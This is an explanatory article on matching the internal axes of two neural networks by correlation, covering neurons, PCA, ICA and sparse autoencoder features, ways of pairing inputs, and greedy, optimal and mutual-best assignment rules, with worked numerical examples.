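# Matching representation axes between neural networks by correlation, and how false matches arise

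## What it means for two models to share a dimension

Correlation-based axis matching compares the internal representations of two neural networks. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, measures how strongly each dimension of one correlates with each dimension of the other, and reorders one network's dimensions so that the best-correlated pairs line up. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used it to test whether four image classifiers with the same architecture but different random initial weights had learned the same features. Others have since applied it to language models and to recordings from monkeys' brains.

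### Representations as tables

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is the input's representation at that layer, and each position in the list is an axis. Stacking the lists for a few thousand inputs gives a table with one row per input and one column per axis. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, starts from this table. Matching uses the columns, each of which holds one axis's values across all the inputs.

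The simplest kind of axis is a neuron, a single unit of the network. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers coming into its layer, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, called an SAE feature, has a strength on every input, and these strengths form a column. Statistical methods such as principal component analysis and independent component analysis also produce columns.

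Tables from two models can have different numbers of columns, but their rows have to correspond. Corresponding rows come from paired inputs, which are items treated as the same for both models, such as one image shown to both, a word and its translation, or an image and its class name. If row 17 of one table comes from a photograph of a goat, row 17 of the other has to come from the same photograph or from the word "goat". Shuffling the rows of one table keeps all its values but breaks this pairing, so the two tables' columns can no longer be compared.

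### Pearson correlation

The usual measure of agreement between two columns is the Pearson correlation, r. For columns a and b, with means ā and b̄:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

Suppose values along one axis of model A and one axis of model B both roughly increase with the size of an animal. The values for these five words are made up.

| Word | A | B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Product |
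|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 1 | 10 | −2 | −20 | 40 |
| rabbit | 2 | 30 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| goat | 3 | 20 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| cow | 4 | 50 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| elephant | 5 | 40 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The products add up to 80. The squared deviations add up to 10 for A and 1,000 for B, so r = 80 / √(10 × 1,000) = 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

B's numbers are ten times larger than A's, but this doesn't affect the correlation. Adding a constant to a column moves its mean by the same amount, so the deviations from the mean don't change. Multiplying a column by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that number, so it cancels. Khosla and Williams (2023) describe the correlation geometrically in *Soft Matching Distance*. If each column is centred and scaled to length one, the correlation is the dot product of the two columns.

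This insensitivity to scale suits neural networks because the scale of a neuron is often arbitrary. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this among many such symmetries. Another applies to neurons that use the tanh function, where flipping the signs of the incoming weights, the constant and the outgoing weights also leaves the output the same. The flip changes the neuron's correlation with a neuron in another network from r to −r, so some researchers rank possible matches by the absolute value of the correlation.

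Correlation misses relationships that aren't roughly linear. Li and colleagues checked how much this mattered by repeating their matching with mutual information, which also detects curved relationships. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

### Why axis numbers carry no meaning

Axis 12 of one model has no special relation to axis 12 of another. If a hidden layer has two neurons that output 3 and 5, and the next layer weights them by 2 and −1, the total is 2×3 − 1×5 = 1. Swapping the two neurons along with their outgoing weights gives −1×5 + 2×3, which is still 1. Reordering the neurons in any hidden layer likewise leaves the network's output unchanged, provided that each neuron keeps its incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights. This property is called permutation symmetry, which Zhao and colleagues trace to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

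For a plain layered network, the number of equivalent orderings of the neurons is at least the product of the factorials of the layer widths, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026). Two hidden layers of ten neurons each allow about 13 trillion orderings. Training from a random start doesn't favour any of them, so a researcher has to match the axes of two networks by their behaviour.

There are exceptions when models share some of their training history. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) trained one image network, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them and trained the rest of the second network from scratch. With only two blocks frozen, the later layers of the two networks were much better correlated, and the researchers lost less accuracy when they connected the front of one network to the back of the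 other without reordering.

### Same information, same subspace, same axes

People who say that two models "represent the same thing" may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

In the weakest sense, two models share a dimension if they hold the same information, so that some function, however complicated, recovers one representation from the other. For example, one model might store the hour of the day as a number from 0 to 23, and another as a point on a circle. Both representations fully determine the hour, but no weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates gives back the number, because the number jumps from 23 to 0 at midnight while the point moves only a short way around the circle.

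A stronger claim is that the models span the same subspace, meaning each axis of one is a weighted sum of the axes of the other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call this kind of agreement "weak alignment" in *Contravariance Theory*, where they also allow a constant offset.

The strongest claim is that the two models use the same individual axes, so that a column of one table is a column of the other after reordering and rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi call this "strong alignment", and it is the only claim that matching tests.

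The animal example shows how much the last two can differ. Suppose model A has a size axis with values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a wildness axis with values 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 for the same five words. These two axes have zero correlation. Suppose model B stores their sum (5, 5, 5, 5, 10) on its first axis and their difference (−3, −1, 1, 3, 0) on its second. Adding B's axes and halving the result gives size, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives wildness, so both models have the same subspace. But each of the four possible pairings of an A axis with a B axis has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value, so there is no correct match. Someone who looked only at B's first axis might well label it "elephant", because that is the only word whose value differs from the others.

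Many popular similarity scores can't detect this because, as Khosla and Williams point out, they stay the same under any rotation of a model's axes. One is centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) and deliberately designed to have this property. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that any neuron in one model matches a neuron in the other.

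In a network with no nonlinear functions, the distinction would hardly matter, since the next layer could undo any rotation. Brown and colleagues tested whether networks with nonlinear functions can also undo a rotation. They rotated a layer of a trained image classifier at random, froze it, retrained everything after it, and repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy dropped about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the directions of individual neurons matter within a network. But two networks don't necessarily settle on the same directions, and in the same study they mostly didn't. The average correlation between matched neurons barely rose as the researchers widened the networks by a factor of up to 32. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks.

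Li and colleagues got a more mixed result. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no partner in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers the shares were 37%, 63%, 92% and 75%. But a weighted sum of 4.7 neurons from the other network, on average, predicted a first-layer neuron fairly well, and 2.5 were enough in the second layer. Small groups of neurons seem to represent the same information in both networks but divide it differently among the individual neurons. In the deeper layers even the weighted sums predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues could not say why. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) measures how finely two networks agree by splitting any match between groups of neurons into the smallest groups that still match. The closer these groups are to single neurons, the more detailed the agreement.

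There is a theoretical argument that the two stronger claims should coincide. A ReLU neuron's response has a kink where its input crosses zero. The kink carries through to the next layer, and a linear map that loses no information can't remove it. Yamins and Nayebi prove from this that if two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every axis, then the individual axes must match. These conditions are demanding, since trained networks usually have more neurons than the task needs and agree only approximately. The proof has a version for approximate agreement, but the measurements above suggest that ordinary image classifiers are some way from the ideal.

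Identical behaviour doesn't establish whether two models share a dimension either. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero gives the activation table another column but leaves the output unchanged. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) used changes like this to build networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs.

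### What a match is good for

The most practical reason interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, want matches is to save labour. Explaining a new model with an SAE means training the SAE, describing thousands of features and checking the descriptions. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) instead took one SAE that already had labels and linked other language models to it by running the same texts through both. It tested the links on 454 neurons of a Llama model whose meaning was already established, and scored how high the right neuron ranked for its own concept, where 1 means always first and random guessing gets 0.015. Links made from a table of correlations scored 0.25, while a rotation fitted to all the axes at once scored 0.97. Correlations clearly carried some of the labels across, but they worked poorly for this job, probably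 because they treat each pair of axes in isolation when many features rise and fall together.

A second use of a shared dimension is to transfer an edit from one model to another. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a direction to its representation while it runs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a learned map to transfer directions that make a model answer in a given language. The transferred directions worked well for some languages but not for others. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) examined when such transfers fail, using 11 language models. A direction that picks out correct answers, transferred through a linear map fitted on ordinary questions, gave 77% of the improvement that the receiving model's own direction gave on one question set, but only 16% on a second. When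 the map's training data also included unlabelled questions with candidate answers attached, the figures rose to 98% and 88%. The choice of paired inputs made the difference, since the original data already included 600 questions from the second set, but without answers, and the direction is applied to a question and an answer together.

These transfers need only a shared subspace. Matching individual axes is useful because it links one identifiable part of a model to one part of another, which matters most for finding features that recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, reason that what many networks learn independently is likely to be fundamental, and so worth studying first. They suggest that if enough of it recurs, researchers could compile something like a periodic table and consult it for each new model. Some evidence links recurrence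 to interpretability. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored neurons in four image networks for how selectively they respond, and in all twelve directed comparisons the more selective neurons had closer counterparts in the other network. The pattern was weaker in three language models. It also appeared between two macaques, though with only 58 and 110 recorded neurons.

All of these uses go wrong if the match is a false correspondence, a pair of axes that do not encode the same property. The label is then attached to the wrong neuron, and anyone who uses that neuron to flag medical text, for example, is tracking a different property. An edit may still change the model's behaviour, which makes the error harder to notice. Armstrong and colleagues cite an experiment by Syed in which a direction carried between model families changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. An apparently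 recurring feature may be two different features with similar columns.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows how badly matching by similarity can fail. The experimenters used a deliberately degraded SAE and 22 features they could switch on one at a time, and matched each feature to an SAE latent by similarity. For 17 of the features, the matched latent never activated in 500 trials with that feature present on its own.

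## Choosing axes that can be compared

A matching procedure compares whatever axes the researcher gives it, so the choice of axes can settle the result before anyone computes a correlation.

Suppose two language models both represent whether a word has to do with cars and whether it has to do with Italy. Each of these features is 1 for a tenth of the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The features are independent, so only 1% of words, such as "Ferrari", have both. Model A gives each feature its own axis. Model B's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so its first axis is (cars + Italy)/√2 and its second is (Italy − cars)/√2.

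| Kind of word | Share of words | A: cars | A: Italy | B: first axis | B: second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars only | 9% | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Italy only | 9% | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Cars correlates at 0.71 with B's first axis and −0.71 with its second, while Italy correlates at 0.71 with both. As with the size and wildness axes earlier, there is no correct one-to-one match, even though both models hold the same information. A matching program would still report two pairs, and 0.71 would pass the 0.7 threshold that both SAE studies discussed below use.

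The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the squared correlations between one rotated axis and all the original features add up to 1. An axis spread evenly over 300 features therefore has a correlation of only 1/√300, or about 0.06, with each.

### Raw neurons

Neurons can be used as axes directly, without a fitting step that could introduce structure of its own. Each neuron is also a part of the network that a researcher can switch off.

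The main argument against using neurons as axes is that many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Two networks could represent the same features with different combinations of neurons, and matching the neurons would then fail for the same reason as in the 45-degree example.

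Polysemantic neurons could still be better than arbitrary axes, according to de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. A neuron might respond to several things but still follow one of them more closely than a random weighted sum of all the neurons would. De Varda and colleagues ran 627 sentences through a set of language models and matched the axes of one small model, Pythia-160M, with those of each of the others. The average correlation was 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes did better in all 12 pairs, so they aren't arbitrary. But a random rotation kept most of the correlation, and a rotation optimised for matching did better than either. Khosla and Williams also found above-chance agreement between the neurons of image networks with different architectures and training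 data.

The small advantage may come from how people train these models. Adam, a popular training algorithm, scales its updates separately for each coordinate, and de Varda and colleagues mention that this may encourage features to line up with single coordinates.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the neurons with directions ordered by variance. It subtracts each column's mean, then finds the direction along which the data vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. If X is the centred table with n rows, its covariance matrix XᵀX/n factors into UD²Uᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix D holds the standard deviations along them.

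PCA is fast, needs no random starting point, and lets a researcher drop directions with little variance. But variance is a poor guide to whether a direction is meaningful. In the 45-degree example, every direction has the same variance, so PCA cannot single out the cars axis. It recovers independent features only if they have different variances and their directions in the representation are at right angles. There is no obvious reason why a network's features would meet either condition.

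The variances also depend on the inputs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, applied PCA to the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They used five collections of text, some overlapping, and compared the directions for each pair of collections. At most 15% of the directions had a close counterpart, and the median was 1%. Each comparison used the same model for both collections, so two different models are unlikely to agree better.

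The axes are also often hard to interpret. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied PCA to word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words. The first few axes mostly tracked how common a word is, and the others had no clear theme.

PCA is still important as preparation for other methods. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, giving Z = XUD⁻¹, whose columns are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It doesn't pick out particular axes because, as *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) points out, any rotation of whitened data is still white. Models A and B in the example are both already white, apart from a common scale.

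### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses information that variances and correlations leave out. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings even though the weights are unknown. When ICA is applied to a neural network, the neurons correspond to the microphones and the features to the voices.

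The standard theory assumes that the sources are statistically independent, that their distributions aren't Gaussian (the bell curve), and that they are mixed into an equal number of recordings in a way that can be undone. Independence is stronger than zero correlation. Model B's two axes, for example, are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever the first is 0, the second must also be 0.

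#### Why mixtures look Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, sums of independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution. A mixture of features is therefore usually more Gaussian than the features themselves, so ICA finds the features by searching for the least Gaussian directions.

Excess kurtosis is one measure of the difference. It is the average fourth power of a variable standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and high for a variable that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. The cars and Italy features each have an excess kurtosis of 5.1. An axis at angle θ to the cars feature has an excess kurtosis of 5.1 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

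| Angle from cars | Correlation with cars | Correlation with Italy | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.1 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 4.5 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.6 |

Beyond 45 degrees the kurtosis rises again, returning to 5.1 at 90 degrees, where the axis matches the Italy feature. An algorithm that keeps turning the axis in whichever direction raises the kurtosis will therefore end up at one of the original features. It would find the same two axes in models A and B when applied to each separately, so matching would work perfectly.

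This method would fail if the features were Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian variables x and y with variance 1 have the joint density exp(−(x² + y²)/2)/2π, which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the axes therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, and the kurtosis is zero at every angle. ICA can handle one Gaussian source, but it can't separate several from each other.

#### The procedure

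Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to each set of embeddings in five steps:

1. Subtract the mean of each column.
2. Whiten the data with PCA.
3. Find the rotation that makes each axis as far from Gaussian as possible, using an algorithm called FastICA.
4. Flip any axis whose skewness is negative.
5. Sort the axes from the most to the least skewed.

FastICA begins with a random direction w of length one and computes y = w·z for every whitened input z. It measures non-Gaussianity by how far the average of log cosh(y) is from 0.3746, the value for a Gaussian. Each update replaces w with

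E[z tanh(y)] − E[1 − tanh²(y)] w

and rescales the result to length one, where E stands for the average over all inputs. The updates stop when the direction no longer changes. To find further axes, the algorithm keeps the new directions at right angles to the others.

Log-cosh is safer than kurtosis because it grows slowly. An input ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers but only 9.3 to the sum of log-cosh values, so a few extreme inputs are less likely to determine an axis.

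Steps 4 and 5 set the signs and order of the components, which ICA can't determine. As with neurons, flipping or reordering the components along with their weights changes nothing. Each sign is chosen to make the skewness, the average cube of the scaled values, positive. A feature that is present in only a few inputs has a long tail on one side, so this rule ensures that high values mean the feature is present. The rule works well for the cars feature, which has a skewness of 2.7. If an axis is nearly symmetric, chance can decide its sign, and its true partner in another model may then have a strong negative correlation with it.

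Sorting makes a list of axes easier to read, but matching them to another model's axes still requires correlations over paired inputs.

#### Why an earlier distortion doesn't matter

Suppose that someone multiplies a model's table X by an invertible matrix Q, which stretches, skews and rotates its axes. Whitening X gives Z, and whitening XQ gives Z′. Both are linear transformations of the same data, so Z′ = ZM for some matrix M. Since both are white,

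I = Z′ᵀZ′/n = Mᵀ(ZᵀZ/n)M = MᵀM.

So M is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening has removed all the stretching and skewing. The remaining rotation doesn't matter because ICA searches through all rotations and should find the same axes, apart from their signs and order. The search is also smaller, because a rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 free numbers, compared with 90,000 for a general 300 × 300 matrix.

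Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by distorting the word embeddings of several languages, each with a different random matrix. Word translation based on ICA axes was 43.3% accurate both before and after the distortion. With a rotation fitted to known translations, accuracy fell from 78% to 20%.

However, whitening can amplify noise. A direction with almost no variance may contain little else, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation gives it the same variance as every other direction. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest discarding such directions before running ICA.

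#### Do the axes mean anything?

Yamagiwa and colleagues used a word intrusion test to measure how interpretable the axes are. They took the five words with the highest values on an axis and added an intruder, a word that ranked in the bottom half on that axis but in the top tenth on another. If the top words were "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", "hamster" would be an obvious intruder. The score is the average distance from the top words to the intruder, divided by the average distance among the top words. A score of 1 means the intruder is, on average, no farther from the top words than they are from each other.

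| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ICA | 1.57 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| ZCA | 1.04 |

ZCA is the form of whitening that changes the original axes least. Varimax is an older rotation method that favours giving each word large values on only a few axes. All four sets of axes are rotations of the same whitened embeddings, so the distances between words are identical. The scores differ only because the methods put different words at the top of each axis, which leads to different intruders. On whitened data, varimax is nearly equivalent to maximising the sum of fourth powers, as kurtosis-based ICA does. Its lower score may therefore be partly due to the sensitivity to extreme values that log cosh avoids.

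This test shows that the top words on an ICA axis are close together in the embedding. No people judged the words, so this is only indirect evidence that a person would see a common theme.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) illustrates what the rotation changes by comparing the words "ultraviolet" and "light". Their cosine similarity, the sum of the products of their scaled values on each axis, is 0.485 with either PCA or ICA axes. With ICA, a single axis whose top words concern the spectrum contributes 0.296 of this. With PCA, the similarity comes from many much smaller products.

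#### What ICA can't do

ICA finds at most as many axes as the representation has dimensions. If a network represents thousands of features in 300 dimensions, most of those features can't have an ICA axis of their own. ICA also assumes that features are independent, and real features aren't fully independent, although Hyvärinen says that ICA often works quite well even when its components are far from independent.

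ICA always returns axes, even for pure noise, which is a more serious problem for matching. With few inputs and many dimensions, some directions will look non-Gaussian by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues considered this unlikely in their data, which had 50,000 words and 300 dimensions per language. FastICA can also get stuck at a suboptimal solution, so Hyvärinen recommends running it from several starting points and checking which axes recur.

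### Sparse autoencoder features

SAEs can have many more features than the representation has dimensions. A common type called TopK keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on embeddings with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, allowing 32 to 128 active features per text. Feature strengths are never negative, so there is no sign to choose.

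However, an SAE's features depend on how it was trained. If the features change from one training run to the next, a failed match between two models may be due more to the SAEs than to the models.

#### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, differed. Each SAE feature has one set of weights for computing its strength and another for its direction. For each set, the researchers looked for the one-to-one matching that made the weights of matched features as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

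SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,072 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs helped only a little. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest available partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who saw only the second SAE might wrongly conclude that the model had no feature for these country names.

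Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more features or more active features per input. Overlap was higher for SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on large strengths than for TopK SAEs. These differences help explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reported that over 90% of features were shared.

Using the same seed for every SAE would hide the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had done this for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They suspect the shared seed helped another team match features between adjacent layers.

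#### Dictionary size

A broad feature in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which can make SAEs of different sizes hard to match. Peng and colleagues argue that this splitting is often temporary. They assume that a representation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE recovers the most common of these first. A larger SAE should then keep the common features and add rarer ones.

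They tested this on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, with SAEs ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 59.7% of the features for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, with a correlation of at least 0.7 over about 90 million texts. When they compared the features' directions instead, the shares were 72.6% and 69.4%. The correlation figures may be slightly too low, because the search considered only the most promising candidates for each feature.

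Feature splitting did occur. In the Gemini SAE with 512 features, one feature was active for nearly all the tested words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent was active for only 24% of the "ab" words, because a separate feature covered most of them. The SAE with 131,072 features again had a general feature for words beginning with "a", which was active for 95% of the "ab" words. Letting the smaller SAEs use more features per text removed this temporary drop, so the cause may be too tight a limit on active features rather than the size of the SAE.

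The same study also found that features depend on the seed, especially in large SAEs. Between two Gemini SAEs with different seeds, 91.8% of directions matched at 512 features, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose than the two papers' titles suggest. Small SAEs mostly learn common features, which tend to recur, and large ones add many rare features, which often don't. But the evidence for stability across sizes comes only from text embedding models and may not apply to the internal layers of a chatbot.

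SAEs trained on different models have directions in different spaces, so researchers have to match their features by correlating strengths. Peng and colleagues did this with their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs and found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, or 8% of the features. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gave 27,000 pairs. Two SAEs of that size trained on the same model would probably also have many unmatched features, so these low shares don't show that the models represent mostly different things. Training a second SAE on each model with a new seed would show how many of the missing matches are due to the SAEs themselves.

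## Pairing inputs, computing correlations and assigning partners

After choosing the axes, a researcher pairs the inputs, correlates every axis of one model with every axis of the other, and uses the resulting table to assign partners. The last step leaves the most room for choice, and four common rules produce four different assignments for the small table in the example below.

### Pairing the inputs

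Inputs are easiest to pair between two image models, because both can process the same image. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of the 1,000 classes, through five image models and treated each photograph as one paired input. A convolutional network applies each pattern detector at many positions in an image, so each detector, counted as one neuron, produces a grid of values. Li and colleagues compared networks with identical layers, so they could pair values from the same position in the same image.

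A dictionary can supply the pairs for two languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues took English–Spanish pairs from MUSE, a public set of bilingual dictionaries, and dropped any pair with a word outside their 50,000-word vocabularies. This left 11,965 pairs, made from 4,991 English words and 10,154 Spanish words. They had already fitted ICA to each language separately, so the dictionary did not affect the axes. Pairing images with words requires a looser link, such as the image's class name, which a later section covers.

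Two language models can process the same text but may split it into different tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model handles one at a time. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, dealt with this by counting bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. They cut the text only where both models have a token boundary. A made-up example shows the result for the phrase "goat cheese", which is 11 bytes long:

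| | Pieces | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | "go", "at", " cheese" | 0, 2, 4, 11 |
| Model B | "goat", " che", "ese" | 0, 4, 8, 11 |
| Shared | "goat", " cheese" | 0, 4, 11 |

If several tokens fall within a shared piece, each neuron's value for that piece is its average over those tokens. A neuron in model A that outputs 0.2 on "go" and 0.8 on "at" has the value 0.5 for "goat". This average is not fully comparable to model B's single value, which is based on the whole word. These models process text from left to right, so model A's value at "go" does not depend on "at".

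Vision transformers, which are image models, have a similar problem. They divide an image into square patches and compute a value per neuron for each patch. A square image 224 pixels wide gives a 14 × 14 grid with 16-pixel patches but a 16 × 16 grid with 14-pixel patches. Dravid and colleagues resampled the coarser grid to the size of the finer one using bilinear interpolation, which makes each new value an average of the nearest old ones, with closer values counting more. This increases the number of positions from 196 to 256 but adds no new observations.

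#### Weighting repeated items

Some pairings repeat the same item many times. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared fastText, which has one vector per word, with BERT, which computes a new vector each time a word occurs. If "the" occurs 5,000 times and "harbour" five times, pairing each BERT vector with its word's fastText vector gives "the" a thousand times as much weight in the correlation as "harbour".

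Their solution was to give each pair a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of times the word occurs. The k pairs for a word then have a total weight of 1, however common the word is. With weights w, the Pearson correlation becomes

r = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are now weighted means too.

The weights don't remove the differences between occurrences. On a BERT axis for ships and the sea, "shore" had a value near zero in a sentence with the verb "shore up" and high values in two sentences about coasts. FastText has only one value per axis for "shore", which can't match both. The correlation would therefore stay below 1 even if the two models represented the sea in the same way.

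### The cross-correlation matrix

The next step is to fill in the cross-correlation matrix, which has a row for each axis of model A and a column for each axis of model B. If X and Y are the two activation tables, with every column scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the matrix for n unweighted pairs is

C = XᵀY / n

The entry in row i and column j of the correlation matrix is the Pearson correlation between axis i of model A and axis j of model B. Two models with 300 axes each give 90,000 correlations, which a laptop can compute in moments.

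The full matrix is hard to store for large models. The largest language models that Dravid and colleagues compared have about 2 million neurons each, so the matrix would have about 4 trillion entries and take about 16 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Dravid and colleagues computed it in blocks and stored only the best candidates for each neuron.

### Four ways to assign partners

Suppose that two models have three axes each, with these correlations:

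| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

#### Greedy matching

Greedy matching pairs the two axes with the highest correlation in the table, removes both and repeats. Here it pairs A1 with B1 at 0.90, then A3 with B3 at 0.40. That leaves A2 and B2, which it pairs at 0.20, even though A2 has a correlation of 0.85 with B1. The three correlations total 1.50.

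Yamagiwa and colleagues used this greedy rule. It is simple and always keeps the strongest pair, but an early choice can leave a later axis with a poor partner. If no correlation is negative, the greedy matching's total correlation is at least half of the best possible total, because each greedy pair rules out at most two pairs from the best matching, and neither of those can have a higher correlation than the greedy pair.

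#### Optimal one-to-one assignment

Optimal assignment looks for the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Three axes allow only six matchings, but 300 axes allow a number with 615 digits, so trying them all is impossible. The Hungarian method finds the best one without doing so:

1. Turn the correlations into costs by subtracting each from the largest, 0.90.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from that whole row.
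3. Subtract the smallest remaining cost in each column from that whole column.
4. Choose zeros so that every row and every column contains exactly one.

After step 3 the table is:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The only valid choice of zeros pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. Their correlations are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.40, for a total of 2.05. The method works because subtracting a constant from a row or column changes the sum of table entries by the same amount for every one-to-one matching, so the matching with the smallest sum stays the same. In larger tables, there may not be enough zeros after step 3, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until there are.

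#### Best partner with repeats

Semi-matching pairs each axis of A with the axis of B that has the highest correlation with it, and allows repeats. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, A3 is paired with B3, and B2 isn't used. The correlations total 2.15, and no one-to-one matching can exceed this because every axis of A already has its highest correlation.

The result of semi-matching depends on which network you start from. Starting from B, B1 and B2 are both matched to A1, and B3 is matched to A3, for a total of 2.10. Semi-matching is useful for checking whether each feature of A exists somewhere in B. It can't be used to reorder B's axes, since one axis can't be in two positions.

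#### Mutual best partners

The last rule keeps a pair only if each axis is the other's best partner. It keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. A2's best partner is B1, but B1's best partner is A1, so A2 is unmatched, and so is B2.

Dravid and colleagues used this rule and a looser version that keeps a pair if each neuron is among the other's k best matches. With k = 2, the example gives five pairs. Both versions need only a short list of candidates for each neuron, which makes them practical for models with millions of neurons. The computation needed for an exact assignment grows roughly with the cube of the number of axes, so doubling the axes requires about eight times as much.

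A mutual best pair can be weakly correlated, as A3 and B3 show. Unless there is a tie, the highest entry in any table belongs to a mutual best pair, so even two unrelated models will have at least one.

#### A higher total can mean worse pairs

| Rule | Pairs | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimal one-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
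| Semi-matching from A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 2.15 | 0.72 |
| Mutual best | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 1.30 | 0.65 |

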